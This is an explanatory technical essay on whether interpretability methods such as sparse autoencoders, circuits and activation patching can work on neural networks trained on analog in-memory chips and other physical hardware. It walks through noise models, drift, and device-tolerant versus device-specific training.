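# Interpretability when learned behaviour depends on the physical substrate

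## Models that depend on their hardware, and what interpretability assumes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long sequence of simple calculations, most of which multiply incoming numbers by stored numbers called weights, which are set during training. Researchers look for parts of the calculation that represent something recognisable and try to trace how those parts lead to an answer. Many of them work on AI safety, where a model's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

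Almost all of this research concerns models on digital hardware, where the choice of machine hardly matters. A language model is in practice a file of weights, which gives nearly the same outputs on any graphics processor (GPU) with enough memory. Small rounding differences arise because chips can add the same numbers in a different order. An explanation that researchers work out on one machine therefore applies to the model on any other.

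A network trained on one analog device may not work the same way on another. Analog hardware represents numbers as physical quantities such as voltages and currents, and according to *A deep learning theory for neural networks grounded in physics* (2021), no two analog devices are exactly alike and nobody can clone one perfectly. If training adjusts the weights to suit the peculiarities of one chip, the weight file describes the network only in combination with that chip. An explanation of the network's behaviour then has to cover the substrate, meaning the physical hardware that carries out the computation, as well as the weights.

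The two most relevant kinds of hardware here are analog in-memory computing (AIMC) and physical neural networks. An AIMC chip stores each weight as a conductance, a measure of how easily current passes, in a grid of memory cells. Input voltages enter along the rows, and the current on each column is already the weighted sum. Physical neural networks are a broader category that covers any trained system in which the behaviour of a material or device performs part of the computation. Wright and Onodera (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, built them from optical, mechanical and electrical systems.

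### Mortal and immortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton's *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) gave this contrast its best-known names. Hinton calls the knowledge in an ordinary model "immortal" because the same weights run on another physical copy of the hardware and so outlast any one machine. A system could instead learn by using unknown properties of its own hardware, such as variations in how its parts connect. Its parameters would then be useful only on that one instance. Hinton calls this kind of computation "mortal" because "it dies with the hardware", a line quoted in Kleiner's *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024).

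The proposal addressed energy use. Digital computers use a lot of power and need precise fabrication so that every copy does exactly the same thing. In a later talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton suggested that machines that learn what to do could give up that guarantee and run on very low-power analog parts with their own quirks. But nobody has a good model of those quirks, and backpropagation, the standard training method, works out how to change each weight by tracing errors backwards through a known description of the computation. Hinton wanted a learning procedure that could exploit analog properties without such a description.

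Hinton points out that mortal computation makes knowledge harder to share. Thousands of identical digital copies can study different data and pool the results by averaging their weight changes. An analog machine can pass on its knowledge only if a younger machine learns to mimic its outputs, which is slow. For interpretability, mimicry is also a poor way to copy a system, since two systems can give the same answers through different internal processes.

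*Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) later developed the idea into a general theory of biologically inspired machines whose software cannot be separated from their hardware. It too stresses that computing inside memory saves the energy otherwise used to move data around. It pictures mortal hardware as a memristor crossbar, which is one form of AIMC grid. But a crossbar can also run a quite portable model, as the next examples show, so the type of chip does not by itself make a computation mortal.

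Kleiner, who studies consciousness, notes that Hinton's text can be read in two ways. A mortal computation might be an ordinary computation whose details an outside programmer does not know, or it might be something that goes beyond a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The difference matters for interpretability because, on the first reading, measurement could in principle supply the missing details, for instance through a digital twin, a software model fitted to the device's measured behaviour. Engineers already simulate analog learning circuits in ordinary software, which fits the first reading and does not support the second.

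### Three degrees of dependence

Between a fully portable model and a fully mortal one there is a range, and three names are enough to divide it up.

A device-tolerant network works on every device of its type with the same weights. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) made two small language models tolerant by retraining them in software with random errors added to the weights. They then tested the models in simulation, using a noise model taken from a real 64-core AIMC chip and drawing fresh errors ten times, which is roughly like programming ten different chips. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original Phi-3-mini dropped from 79.9% to an average of 58.5%, and its score varied by about 8 points between draws. The retrained version averaged 71.4% and varied by about 1 point, so it was tolerant in the sense that its score hardly depended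 on which set of errors it got.

A device-calibrated network shares most of its weights across devices but needs a small correction for each one. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for RRAM-based In-Memory Computing using DoRA*, left the weights in the analog grid alone and kept the corrections in ordinary digital memory. If X is the input to a layer and W the weights in the grid, the corrected output is

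Y = M ∘ (XW + XAB)

A and B are small, narrow matrices, M is a list of scaling factors, and ∘ scales each output by its own factor. In the larger of the two image classifiers, the corrections amount to 2.34% of the parameters. Calibration adjusts A, B and M until each layer's output matches that of the same layer on a GPU. In a simulation where conductances had drifted by 20%, the smaller classifier's accuracy fell from 65.6% to 45.05%, and calibration with a single sample raised it to 58.44%.

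A device-specific network works properly only on the device it was trained on. An early example is *Precise deep neural network computation on imprecise low-power analog hardware* (2016), which describes measuring the individual circuits on a chip and then training the network around those measurements, and demonstrates the procedure on a fabricated prototype. *The Reciprocal tau-Cell* (2026) shows why this can help. Weights copied from software into circuits with a transistor mismatch of 1.3 millivolts kept 93.3% test accuracy, but at 5 millivolts the median was 76.7% and the worst circuit managed 53%. The distortion was different on every chip. Retraining the four worst circuits, each on its own hardware, raised their accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%. These results give a reason to fit weights to one circuit, but they don't establish whether the refitted weights would fail on another.

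Training a model on a physical device does not always tie it to that device. *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training* (2024) claims that it does, because manufacturing differences prevent the model from being transferred. But in *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training* (2023), models trained on one chip kept their accuracy when moved to another, with a drop of less than 2% for an image network called VGG-8, while models trained in ordinary floating-point arithmetic lost a good deal. Exposure to one chip's errors had apparently made the network robust to similar errors. Finding out how much a model depends on its hardware therefore requires moving its weights to another device and testing it there.

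### What interpretability researchers look for, and how

When a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of intermediate numbers, called its activations. In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects how the model expresses it. This structure is usually a direction, meaning a particular mixture of neurons. Single neurons make poor units of analysis because many respond to several unrelated things. The common explanation is that networks store more features than they have neurons, though Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis.

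A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to undo the mixing. It takes an activation h, encodes it as a long list z of feature strengths, and rebuilds h from z with a learned dictionary D. Training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, so that only a few are active at a time, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If this works, each dictionary entry responds to one recognisable thing.

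A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable part of a model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues give the induction head circuit as an example, in which two attention heads cooperate so that a language model can learn from patterns in its own prompt. (Attention heads are the parts of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, that move information between positions in the text.)

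A probe is a small classifier that reads a property off a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A successful probe proves that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers have to change the activations, for example by adding a steering vector, a direction that shifts the model's behaviour. One known direction moves language models towards or away from refusing a request, though Barez and colleagues warn that finding it does not rule out other structures that also govern refusal.

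Ablation means disabling a component and observing what the model can no longer do. Activation patching means replacing an activation in one run with the activation from another. Suppose a researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is", saves one activation, and inserts it into a run on "The capital of Italy is". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that activation carried the information about the country. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) describe a stricter version, the interchange intervention, in which researchers accept a proposed explanation only if it correctly predicts the effect of each swap.

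### Six assumptions about the hardware

Researchers developed all these methods on digital machines, and the methods rely on six assumptions: repeated runs give the same results, researchers can read internal states, they can alter those states, the recorded weights and connections are the ones the network actually uses, features keep their meaning across copies of a model, and circuits found in one copy apply to the others. Whether the first three hold depends mostly on how engineers built the hardware, while the last three depend on how closely training fitted the network to its device.

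On a GPU, a researcher can run the same input twice, change one activation the second time, and attribute any difference in the output to that change. On an analog chip, two runs differ even without a change because of dynamic noise, the variation from run to run on a single device. Seet and colleagues consider this a disadvantage of analog hardware, since noise obscures which internal states produce which behaviour. Averaging helps but can take many runs. If noise gives an output a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the averages of n normal runs and n altered runs has a standard error of σ√(2/n). An effect half the size of σ then takes 32 runs of each kind to show up at two standard errors. Device-tolerant networks have this problem as much as any other, because their tolerance concerns outputs, and the activations behind those outputs may still vary.

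Reading internal states is fairly easy on some analog chips. In the design Büchel and colleagues assume, the signal is converted back to digital form after each grid, at 8 bits, and separate digital units compute the attention. A probe or an SAE could attach at those points. A network with several optical or electrical stages in a row has no such points unless it is built with sensors, which add their own errors. If the network is device-tolerant, researchers can study the software copy instead and accept some error. The software copy of a device-specific network computes something else, so a missing sensor is a much more serious problem there.

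Altering states is harder than reading them. Steering, ablation and patching all require a researcher to set chosen values at one place and let the rest of the computation follow. The digital stages of an AIMC chip allow this, however much the model depends on its hardware, but a network of resistors does not, at least in the usual sense. Current can flow either way through a resistor and all the voltages settle together, so forcing the voltage at one point shifts its neighbours on every side, including those that a diagram would place earlier in the computation. Barez and colleagues define circuits on a directed graph without loops, where influence runs one way, and a system that settles into equilibrium does not come with such a graph. Many physical networks that learn on their own hardware settle in this way, so device-specific networks are the most likely to have this problem.

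A different problem is that the weight file records nominal weights, which can differ from the effective weights that the device applies. In a device-tolerant network, the difference is a modest error that the network was trained to tolerate. In a device-calibrated network, the shared file is incomplete, and an analyst also needs the corrections for the device in question. In a device-specific network, the file can mislead the analyst. For example, if a memory cell always delivers 20% less than its setting, training will set it to 1.25 to produce an effective weight of 1.0. Anyone who reads the file will then overestimate the connection's strength, and copying the file to a chip without this fault will make the connection too strong. Stray coupling between neighbouring cells can also act as a connection that no file lists.

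Features mean the same thing in two digital copies of one file, so the debate over whether features keep their meaning is about models that different people train separately. Barez and colleagues distinguish weak universality, where such models arrive at similar algorithms, from strong universality, where their internal representations also converge, and they find the evidence for the strong version fragile. Copies of a network on different analog devices fall somewhere between identical files and separately trained models. Device-tolerant copies start from the same nominal weights, so their features probably stay close, but training that scores only the final answer doesn't guarantee this. The calibration method of Dong and colleagues protects features by matching every layer to the GPU version, but it minimises the average squared error, so a faint or rare feature could shift without adding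 much to that average. Device-specific networks are the closest to separately trained models, and an SAE from one device would transfer to another only if something like strong universality held.

Circuits are more vulnerable than features to hardware differences, because a circuit depends on more parts staying the same. Even training a model to tolerate device variation may not preserve its circuits. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ABNAT*, simulated analog noise in transformers and found that conventional noise-aware training can leave a model with correct, confident answers but badly distorted attention patterns. A diagram of attention heads drawn from the software copy might therefore be wrong for the chip even if the chip does well on every benchmark. In models that depend on a specific device, the wiring itself can differ. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable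 Selection* (2026) let training choose which electrodes of a device should receive which input signals, and the preferred choices differed between devices A and B. An explanation in terms of particular electrodes would have to be worked out again for each device.

### How much direct evidence exists

Most of the reasoning above is inference. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run a feature or circuit analysis on a large model tuned to one physical device. For transformers, the closest work is by Yao and colleagues, who studied simulated noise and attention patterns but did not use a dictionary of features or fit a model to a single chip.

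For small systems there is more. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, simulated a circuit of 1,247 transistors that learned to recognise handwritten digits through local voltage adjustments, and it classified 353 of 360 test images correctly. They then worked out how each pixel contributes to each digit's score, using

S = E[x · ∂D/∂x]

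where x is the voltage at the pixel, D is the score for the digit, and E is the average over the test images. The maps make sense to a human reader. The score for 3 draws on the top bar and the lower-right tail, and ink on the left counts against it, since an 8, a 5 or a 2 may have strokes there. But in this circuit every transistor connects an input directly to an output. There is no hidden layer, hence no internal features to find, and the maps explain the influence of inputs on outputs and nothing in between. The three versions that Pandey and colleagues trained with mismatched transistors and measurement noise each reached 96.9%. Comparing the maps of those three would be a cheap first test of whether explanations survive a change of device.

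A more surprising result comes from physics. Stern, Guzman and colleagues (2024), in *Physical networks become what they learn*, studied simulated networks of adjustable resistors. The voltages in such a network settle where the dissipated power is lowest. Training changes the resistors so that this settled state is also the right answer, and the double requirement leaves a trace. Each network has a softest mode, the pattern of voltages into which a disturbance pushes it most easily. When the network has learned one task and one soft mode dominates, the importance of resistor i to the task is approximately proportional to

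(Δᵢv)²

where Δᵢv is the voltage difference across that resistor in the softest mode v. An experimenter can estimate the mode by disturbing the network at random and recording its response. That picks out the resistors that matter most without any knowledge of the task, and without a weight file either, since the measurement reflects the effective conductances.

*Microscopic imprints of learned solutions in adaptive resistor networks* (2024) extends the analysis to more complex tasks and claims to offer physical insight that artificial neural networks do not permit. If that is right, analog hardware can help interpretability as well as create obstacles for it. But the derivation by Stern and colleagues assumes weak inputs, to which the network responds linearly, and they leave cases with several relevant soft modes to future work. It also identifies the important resistors but not what any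 of them represents.

Replication is also a practical obstacle to progress on larger systems. The review *Training of Physical Neural Networks* (2024) notes that some systems that learn on their own hardware are delicate, expensive and harder to replicate than those trained in software. Anyone can check a published circuit analysis of an open-weight language model by downloading the model, but a second laboratory would need the device itself to check a claim about a device-specific network.

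## How analog hardware changes a network's computation

The weighted sums in one layer of a neural network together make up a matrix-vector multiplication. An analog in-memory computing (AIMC) chip performs this multiplication on tiles, each a grid of memory cells with circuits around its edges. Several steps in this process can make the chip's result differ from what the weights in the file would give.

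### One multiplication on a tile

*Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Luquin, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) simulates a tile with 512 rows and 512 columns. A conductance cannot be negative, so most chips store each weight in at least two cells, one for positive values and one for negative (Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues, 2023, *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*). A weight of −0.4 leaves the positive cell near zero and sets the negative cell to 40% of its range.

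A converter turns each digital input into a voltage pulse on its row. Luquin and colleagues keep the voltage at 200 millivolts and let the size of the input determine how long the pulse lasts. By Ohm's law, each cell passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, which performs the multiplication. The currents in a column then merge on a shared wire, which adds them. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column turns the total into a whole number, which digital circuits then rescale.

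### The noisy forward pass

Engineers simulate this process with a standard equation. Rasch, Mackin and colleagues (2023), in *Hardware-aware training for large-scale and diverse deep learning inference workloads*, and Lammie, Vasilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Accuracy of Analog-Based In-Memory Computing Accelerators Post-Training*, use close variants of it. With the lasting and the random weight errors written separately, it is

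yᵢ = aᵢ · Q_out( Σⱼ (wᵢⱼ + δᵢⱼ + σ_w ξᵢⱼ) · Q_in(xⱼ) + Vᵢ(x) + σ_out ξᵢ ) + bᵢ

Here yᵢ is output i, xⱼ is input j, and wᵢⱼ is the nominal weight between them, on a scale from −1 to 1. Σⱼ sums over all the inputs. Programming errors and drift shift the stored weight from its nominal value by δᵢⱼ. The term σ_w ξᵢⱼ is read noise, where σ_w sets the size of the noise and ξᵢⱼ is a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, drawn again for every multiplication.

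Q_in rounds each input to a level that the converter can produce (255 levels at 8 bits) and clips anything outside the converter's range. Vᵢ(x) is the error from voltage lost along the wires, and it depends on all the inputs x. The circuits at the end of the column add their own random noise, σ_out ξᵢ, where ξᵢ is another random number of the same kind. Q_out is the rounding and clipping in the ADC. The digital circuits then multiply by a scale aᵢ and add an offset bᵢ, which puts the result in the right units for the next layer. Without the errors, rounding and clipping, this reduces to an ordinary layer, aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ.

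Rasch and colleagues took their simulation settings from measurements on phase-change memory (PCM), which stores a value in the proportion of crystalline to glassy material in each cell. The output noise is 0.04 on a scale from −10 to 10, about half a step of an 8-bit ADC. Ten full-strength inputs on full-strength weights are enough to reach the limit of 10 and saturate a column of 512, though in practice positive and negative products mostly cancel. With random weights and inputs, the simulated tile's outputs differ from the exact ones by about 15% before any drift. This is roughly the error of 4-bit digital arithmetic, but the analog error changes over time as the cells drift.

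### Which errors last and which change

| Error | Same input again, same chip | Different input | Another chip | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding in the converters | Same, for the same signal | Changes by a known rule | Same, if the converters match | Same |
| Programming error | Same | Same weight error | Different | Same until someone rewrites the cell |
| Device mismatch | Same | Same parameter error | Different | Mostly the same |
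| Voltage drop along wires | Same | Changes | Similar, if design and weights match | Changes as conductances drift |
| Read noise | Different | Different | Different | Different, often larger |
| Drift and temperature | Nearly the same | Same weight error | Different | Different |

**Static deviations.** To program a cell, the chip writes a value, reads it back and corrects it until it is close enough. Some error remains. Rasch and colleagues give its standard deviation for PCM as

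σ = 0.263 + 1.965r − 1.173r² microsiemens

where r is the target conductance as a fraction of the maximum. This comes to 1.06 microsiemens at full conductance and 0.45 at a tenth of it. In proportion to its size, then, the smaller weight has an error about four times as large.

Programming error stays fixed until someone writes to the cell again. It is the largest source of noise on the 64-core chip behind the simulations by Büchel and colleagues. It does not come directly from differences between cells, because the write-and-check procedure mostly removes those. Loading the same file into the same chip again would therefore produce new errors. A network that had come to rely on the old errors would be specific to one programming of the chip as well as to the chip itself.

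Reprogramming an analog chip does not remove the mismatch between its transistors. Wunderlich, Kungl and colleagues (2018), in *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, measured this mismatch on a prototype of BrainScaleS 2, a chip whose analog circuits imitate spiking neurons. Circuits with identical settings responded at different speeds, and calibrating each one individually brought the deviations below 5%. Even after calibration, the same train of input spikes produced different responses from one trial to the next.

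Experimenters separate static deviation from dynamic noise by presenting the same input many times. Each circuit's average response reveals its static deviation, and the scatter around that average is the dynamic noise. *DelGrad* (2024) describes such measurements on spiking hardware, where the variation between trials was small. In Rasch and colleagues' model of phase-change memory, the fast read noise on a full-strength weight is slightly under 2% of the weight.

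**Drift.** The conductance of a PCM cell falls after programming. At time t it is

g(t) = g₀ · ((t + 20 s) / 20 s)^(−ν)

where g₀ is the conductance just after programming and ν is a drift coefficient that differs from cell to cell. A cell with ν = 0.05 loses 23% of its conductance in an hour and 51% in a year. A chip can correct the average loss by running some known inputs and rescaling its outputs, but a single scale factor cannot correct the differences between cells. Two cells with coefficients of 0.05 and 0.06 end up 5% apart after an hour and 13% apart after a year.

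How conductance changes over time depends on the material. In the resistive memory that IBM's *Inference with Analog CMO-ReRAM Statistical Model* describes, it shifts abruptly in the first few seconds and then much more slowly. Temperature and ageing also change the amount of noise, so *Variance-Aware Noisy Training* (2025) argues that a noise profile measured once may not describe the chip later.

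Whether drift counts as static depends on the timescale. Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, in *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems*, class it as dynamic, as do Büchel and colleagues. But Rasch and colleagues calculate the drifted weights once and hold them fixed for a whole test set, which is reasonable if the test takes minutes. Researchers could also treat drift as static in an interpretability experiment that lasts an afternoon, but not in a safety monitor that has to work for a year.

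**Voltage drop.** Wires have resistance, so the cells in a column do not all receive the full voltage. Rasch and colleagues assume 0.35 ohms of wire between neighbouring cells, or 179 ohms over 512 rows. At 100 microamps, the largest current that Luquin and colleagues allow in their simulations, the voltage would fall by at most about 18 of the 200 millivolts over that length. Mannocci and colleagues list this error as static. Leaving noise aside, it repeats exactly when the inputs repeat, but it changes when any input on the column changes, because every input alters the current in the shared wire.

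Voltage drop complicates interpretability because one input's contribution depends on which others are active, so switching off one input to measure its effect also slightly changes the contributions of the rest. How much this matters in practice is not settled. Rasch and colleagues made their simulated voltage drop more than ten times larger without much loss of accuracy. Luquin and colleagues, who simulated the currents through each pulse instead of averaging them, call it the most significant circuit error. They found that training with simple random noise protected against it less than against read noise. Their more detailed simulation is probably the better guide to individual activations, even if the final answers often remain correct.

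### Why training can use a static error but not a random one

Suppose that one output should equal t, and that training adjusts the weights on a single device to minimise the squared error. If δⱼ is the static deviation of weight j, and the read noise on each weight has standard deviation σ, the average squared error is

E[(y − t)²] = (Σⱼ (wⱼ + δⱼ)xⱼ − t)² + σ² Σⱼ xⱼ²

Training can bring the first term to zero by finding weights that, combined with the deviations, give the right result. The second term doesn't contain the weights, so changing them can't reduce it. In a deeper network, training can still limit the damage from noise by making later layers less sensitive to it. But it can't make the network rely on a particular random value, because the noise differs on each run.

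The training signal depends only on the sum wⱼ + δⱼ, so training keeps a deviation that happens to help, just as it would keep a designed weight. If training instead draws new simulated errors at every step, as in the noise-injection methods of the next section, δⱼ is also random and the network can only learn to tolerate it.

Wunderlich and colleagues show another use for dynamic noise. Their chip learned a simplified version of the video game Pong by trial and reward, and the noise served only to vary the moves it tried. Learning adjusted the chip's weights to suit the static deviations in each neuron circuit's excitability.

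### The same four weights on two devices

A small invented example shows both kinds of error. The inputs are 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.0, and the nominal weights are 0.50, −0.40, 0.80 and 0.20. The correct output is

0.50 × 1.0 − 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.80 × 0.5 − 0.20 × 1.0 = 0.50

Devices A and B both load these weights, but each has its own mismatch. The example leaves out rounding, drift and voltage drop.

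| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Device A without noise | 0.54 | −0.42 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Device A, run 1 | 0.55 | −0.42 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Device A, run 2 | 0.54 | −0.40 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.61 |
| Device B without noise | 0.47 | −0.44 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Device B, run 1 | 0.46 | −0.42 | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
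| Device B, run 2 | 0.46 | −0.46 | 0.78 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

Device A is consistently too high and device B consistently too low, and both vary a little between runs. Averaging over enough runs would remove this variation, but the averages would settle at 0.58 for A and 0.40 for B, not 0.50.

Suppose that training on device A lowers the first nominal weight from 0.50 to 0.42. The mismatch still adds 0.04, so the effective weight is 0.46 and the output without noise is exactly 0.50. With the same noise as before, the two runs give 0.49 and 0.53. The new file gives 0.32 on device B, where the original gave 0.40, so the correction for device A has moved device B's output further from the right answer.

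### How digital hardware compares

Digital chips make errors too, but the largest one, from quantization, is the same on every chip and in every run. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory. With 4 bits and 15 evenly spaced levels from −1 to 1, the third weight in the example changes from 0.80 to 0.86. Training can adapt to a fixed error like this. Büchel and colleagues think models trained with 4-bit rounding perform worse under analog noise because they overfit to the rounding. In simulation, analog noise lowered the average score across nine benchmarks by 5 points for the 4-bit version of Phi-3-mini and by 2 points for the version trained with random noise.

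GPUs also show the small rounding differences, mentioned earlier, that depend on the order of additions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that in language models this order changes mainly with the batch, the set of requests that a server processes together. A different batch size can lead the software to split up the sums differently, and a user can't control how many other people are sending requests. The common explanation, that the GPU's many cores finish unpredictably, is mostly wrong for these models. In its test, the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave identical bits each time. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) also distinguishes variation with the batch from variation from run to run, which is uncommon in current models.

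Changing the order of additions can change the text a model produces. Thinking Machines asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the engineers kept the order of additions the same in every run, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout.

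Differences between GPU models are similarly small. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven test multiplications in 32-bit arithmetic on three generations of Nvidia GPU. With standard software, none of the seven gave the same bits on all three. Where two GPUs disagreed, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, but by at most about five millionths of the output scale. The simulated analog tile's 15% error is about 30,000 times larger, though the two figures measure error in slightly different ways. The gap between analog error and GPU differences is much narrower in the 16-bit format that language models usually run in, where a single rounding can change a number by up to 0.4%.

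Small differences can still add up over a long answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. The competition has only 30 problems, so a 9% difference is about three answers.

Engineers can remove these differences in software, but they have no such fix for read noise. Cooper and colleagues wrote code that always adds in the same order, and it gave identical bits for all seven multiplications on all three GPUs. They also found that one model's standard prompt includes the current date, so test runs that extended past midnight seemed to show differences between GPUs on up to 37.6% of prompts that otherwise matched.

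### Physical networks without a weight matrix

The AIMC equation has a place for each weight and each error. Many physical neural networks do not divide up so neatly, and a more general description is

y = f(x; θ, d, h)

where θ stands for the settings that an engineer can adjust, d for the fixed peculiarities of the device, and h for its state after earlier inputs. In their survey *Beyond Silicon*, Fischer, Ay and colleagues (2026) give examples of what can take the place of a weight: the resistance of a fluid channel, say, or the stiffness of a mechanical lattice. The material itself may also supply the nonlinear steps, for instance when a beam suddenly buckles.

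In some optical networks, light from many inputs passes through the same components, so one setting can affect many connections at once, and a fault in one component spreads across all of them. *Metadevices that compute* (2026) notes that settings calculated in software transfer to the device only if the software model represents it accurately enough. In their chapter of the *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025), Spall, Guo and Lvovsky expect significant errors from such a transfer, because no simulation is perfect.

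Nanowire networks are even harder to describe with a weight file. They are random tangles of tiny wires, and the junctions where the wires cross change their resistance as current flows. According to *Characterizing Memristive Nanowire Network Models via a Unified Computational Framework* (2025), the junctions can evolve until the network sends current along a few highly selective pathways. The inputs alter the network that processes them. Even without noise, two runs with the same input can differ if different inputs came before, so a researcher who wants to repeat an experiment has to restore the junctions' earlier state as well as the input.

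Engineers often leave such a material as it is and train only a simple digital layer that reads its responses, an approach called reservoir computing. Fischer and colleagues mention versions that use a bucket of water or the body of a soft robot. The weight file holds only the trained layer, and everything between the input and the readout happens in the material.

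## How training makes a network tolerate its hardware or depend on it

Whether a network comes to depend on its device is largely a matter of what its training minimises. Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are. Engineers can aim for a low average loss over all the devices that a factory might produce, or for a low loss on the one device in front of them. If w stands for the nominal weights and δ for a device's static deviations, the two objectives are

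All devices: minimise E[L(w + δ)], the average over δ

Device A only: minimise L(w + δ_A)

Hardware-aware training adds simulated errors to a network in software so that the network learns to tolerate its hardware. In-situ training runs a physical device inside the training loop, which makes the network depend on that device unless engineers prevent this.

### One weight under both objectives

A single weight is enough to show the difference. Suppose its ideal value is w\*, the loss is the squared error (w + δ − w\*)², and δ has mean 0 and variance σ² across devices. The average loss over all devices is then

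E[(w + δ − w\*)²] = (w − w\*)² + σ²

The best choice is w = w\*. This leaves a loss of σ², because no single setting can cancel errors that differ between devices.

On device A alone, the loss falls to zero at w = w\* − δ_A. If an engineer copies this setting to device B, the error there is δ_B − δ_A. The two deviations are independent, so the average loss on B is

E[(δ_B − δ_A)²] = σ² + σ² = 2σ²

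Tuning has removed all of the loss on A and doubled it everywhere else. The weight now includes −δ_A, a correction that works only on A. The file stores just the total, w\* − δ_A, so an analyst cannot tell how much of the number comes from the task and how much from the chip.

Engineers can also train one setting on several devices at once. With n devices, the best setting cancels the average of their deviations, and the expected loss on a new device is σ²(1 + 1/n). This loss is 2σ² after training on one device, 1.33σ² after three and 1.1σ² after ten, so a few extra devices remove most of the excess over σ².

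A doubled loss is fairly mild, and some real transfers fail much worse. The example doesn't show that the same weight error can be harmless in one trained network and ruin another.

### Why noise favours flat minima

Suppose that training adds a small random error εᵢ to each weight, with mean 0 and variance σ², and draws new errors at every step. For small errors, the loss is approximately

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + Σᵢ gᵢεᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ Hᵢⱼεᵢεⱼ

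where g is the gradient (the slope of the loss along each weight) and H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves. On average the middle term vanishes, because the errors have mean 0. If the errors are independent, the products of two different errors also average to zero. What remains is

E[L(w + ε)] ≈ L(w) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

where tr(H), the trace, is the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. For the single weight above, the second derivative is 2 and the extra loss is σ², as before.

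Training with noise therefore tends to reach a flat minimum, where the weights can shift without much harm, rather than a narrow one with the same loss. Training on one device has no such tendency unless the device is itself noisy. If that training ends in a narrow minimum, where tr(H) is large, moving the network to another device raises the loss by about σ² · tr(H), which could explain the worst failures.

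Another remedy that follows from the formula is to make σ smaller. A memory cell's physics determines the error in its conductance, but the error in the weight depends on how the weights fit into the cell's range. One very large weight takes up most of the range and pushes the others towards zero, where the relative error is highest. Removing such outliers reduces the relative error of the other weights without making the network any flatter.

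### Retraining a language model to tolerate noise

Büchel and colleagues used both remedies for their analog foundation models, the retrained versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B. The companies behind the original models had not released their training text, so the researchers generated 20 billion tokens of text by sampling from the models themselves. That is less than 1% of the amount used in the original training.

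The next step was distillation, in which the analog version learned to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next token. The text served only as prompts, whereas ordinary next-token training on new text would have pulled the model towards that text. In a smaller trial with a billion tokens from the web, leaving out distillation lowered the average score by 8 points. Distillation keeps the outputs close to the original's but doesn't directly constrain the features or circuits that produce them.

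During this training, the software simulated the chip. It rounded the inputs and outputs of each analog layer to 8 bits and replaced each weight w with

w + γ · w_max · τ

where w_max is the largest absolute weight feeding the same output, τ is a fresh random number from a standard normal distribution, and γ is 0.02 for Phi-3-mini. The typical error was thus 2% of the largest weight. More noise made the model more robust but less accurate when no noise was present, and 2% gave the best score under noise. Büchel and colleagues also tried errors that grew with the size of the weight, as they do on the real chip, and found no benefit. They concluded that the small weights were the ones that needed protection.

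After every update, the software also clipped each weight to within a few standard deviations of zero. In a comparison on 10 billion tokens, retraining with clipping alone raised Phi-3-mini's average score under chip noise by 2.5 points, and adding noise injection raised it by another 0.5. The comparison slightly favours clipping, because the 2.5 points include any other benefits of the retraining. Still, it suggests that a smaller σ helped these models more than a flatter minimum did.

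The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, in percent. The noise is the simulated programming error of the 64-core phase-change chip.

| Model | Original, no noise | Original, noise | 4-bit quantization-aware, noise | Analog foundation model, no noise | Analog foundation model, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 70.0 | 62.0 | 60.6 | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 45.5 | 35.7 | 37.9 | 43.2 | 40.9 |

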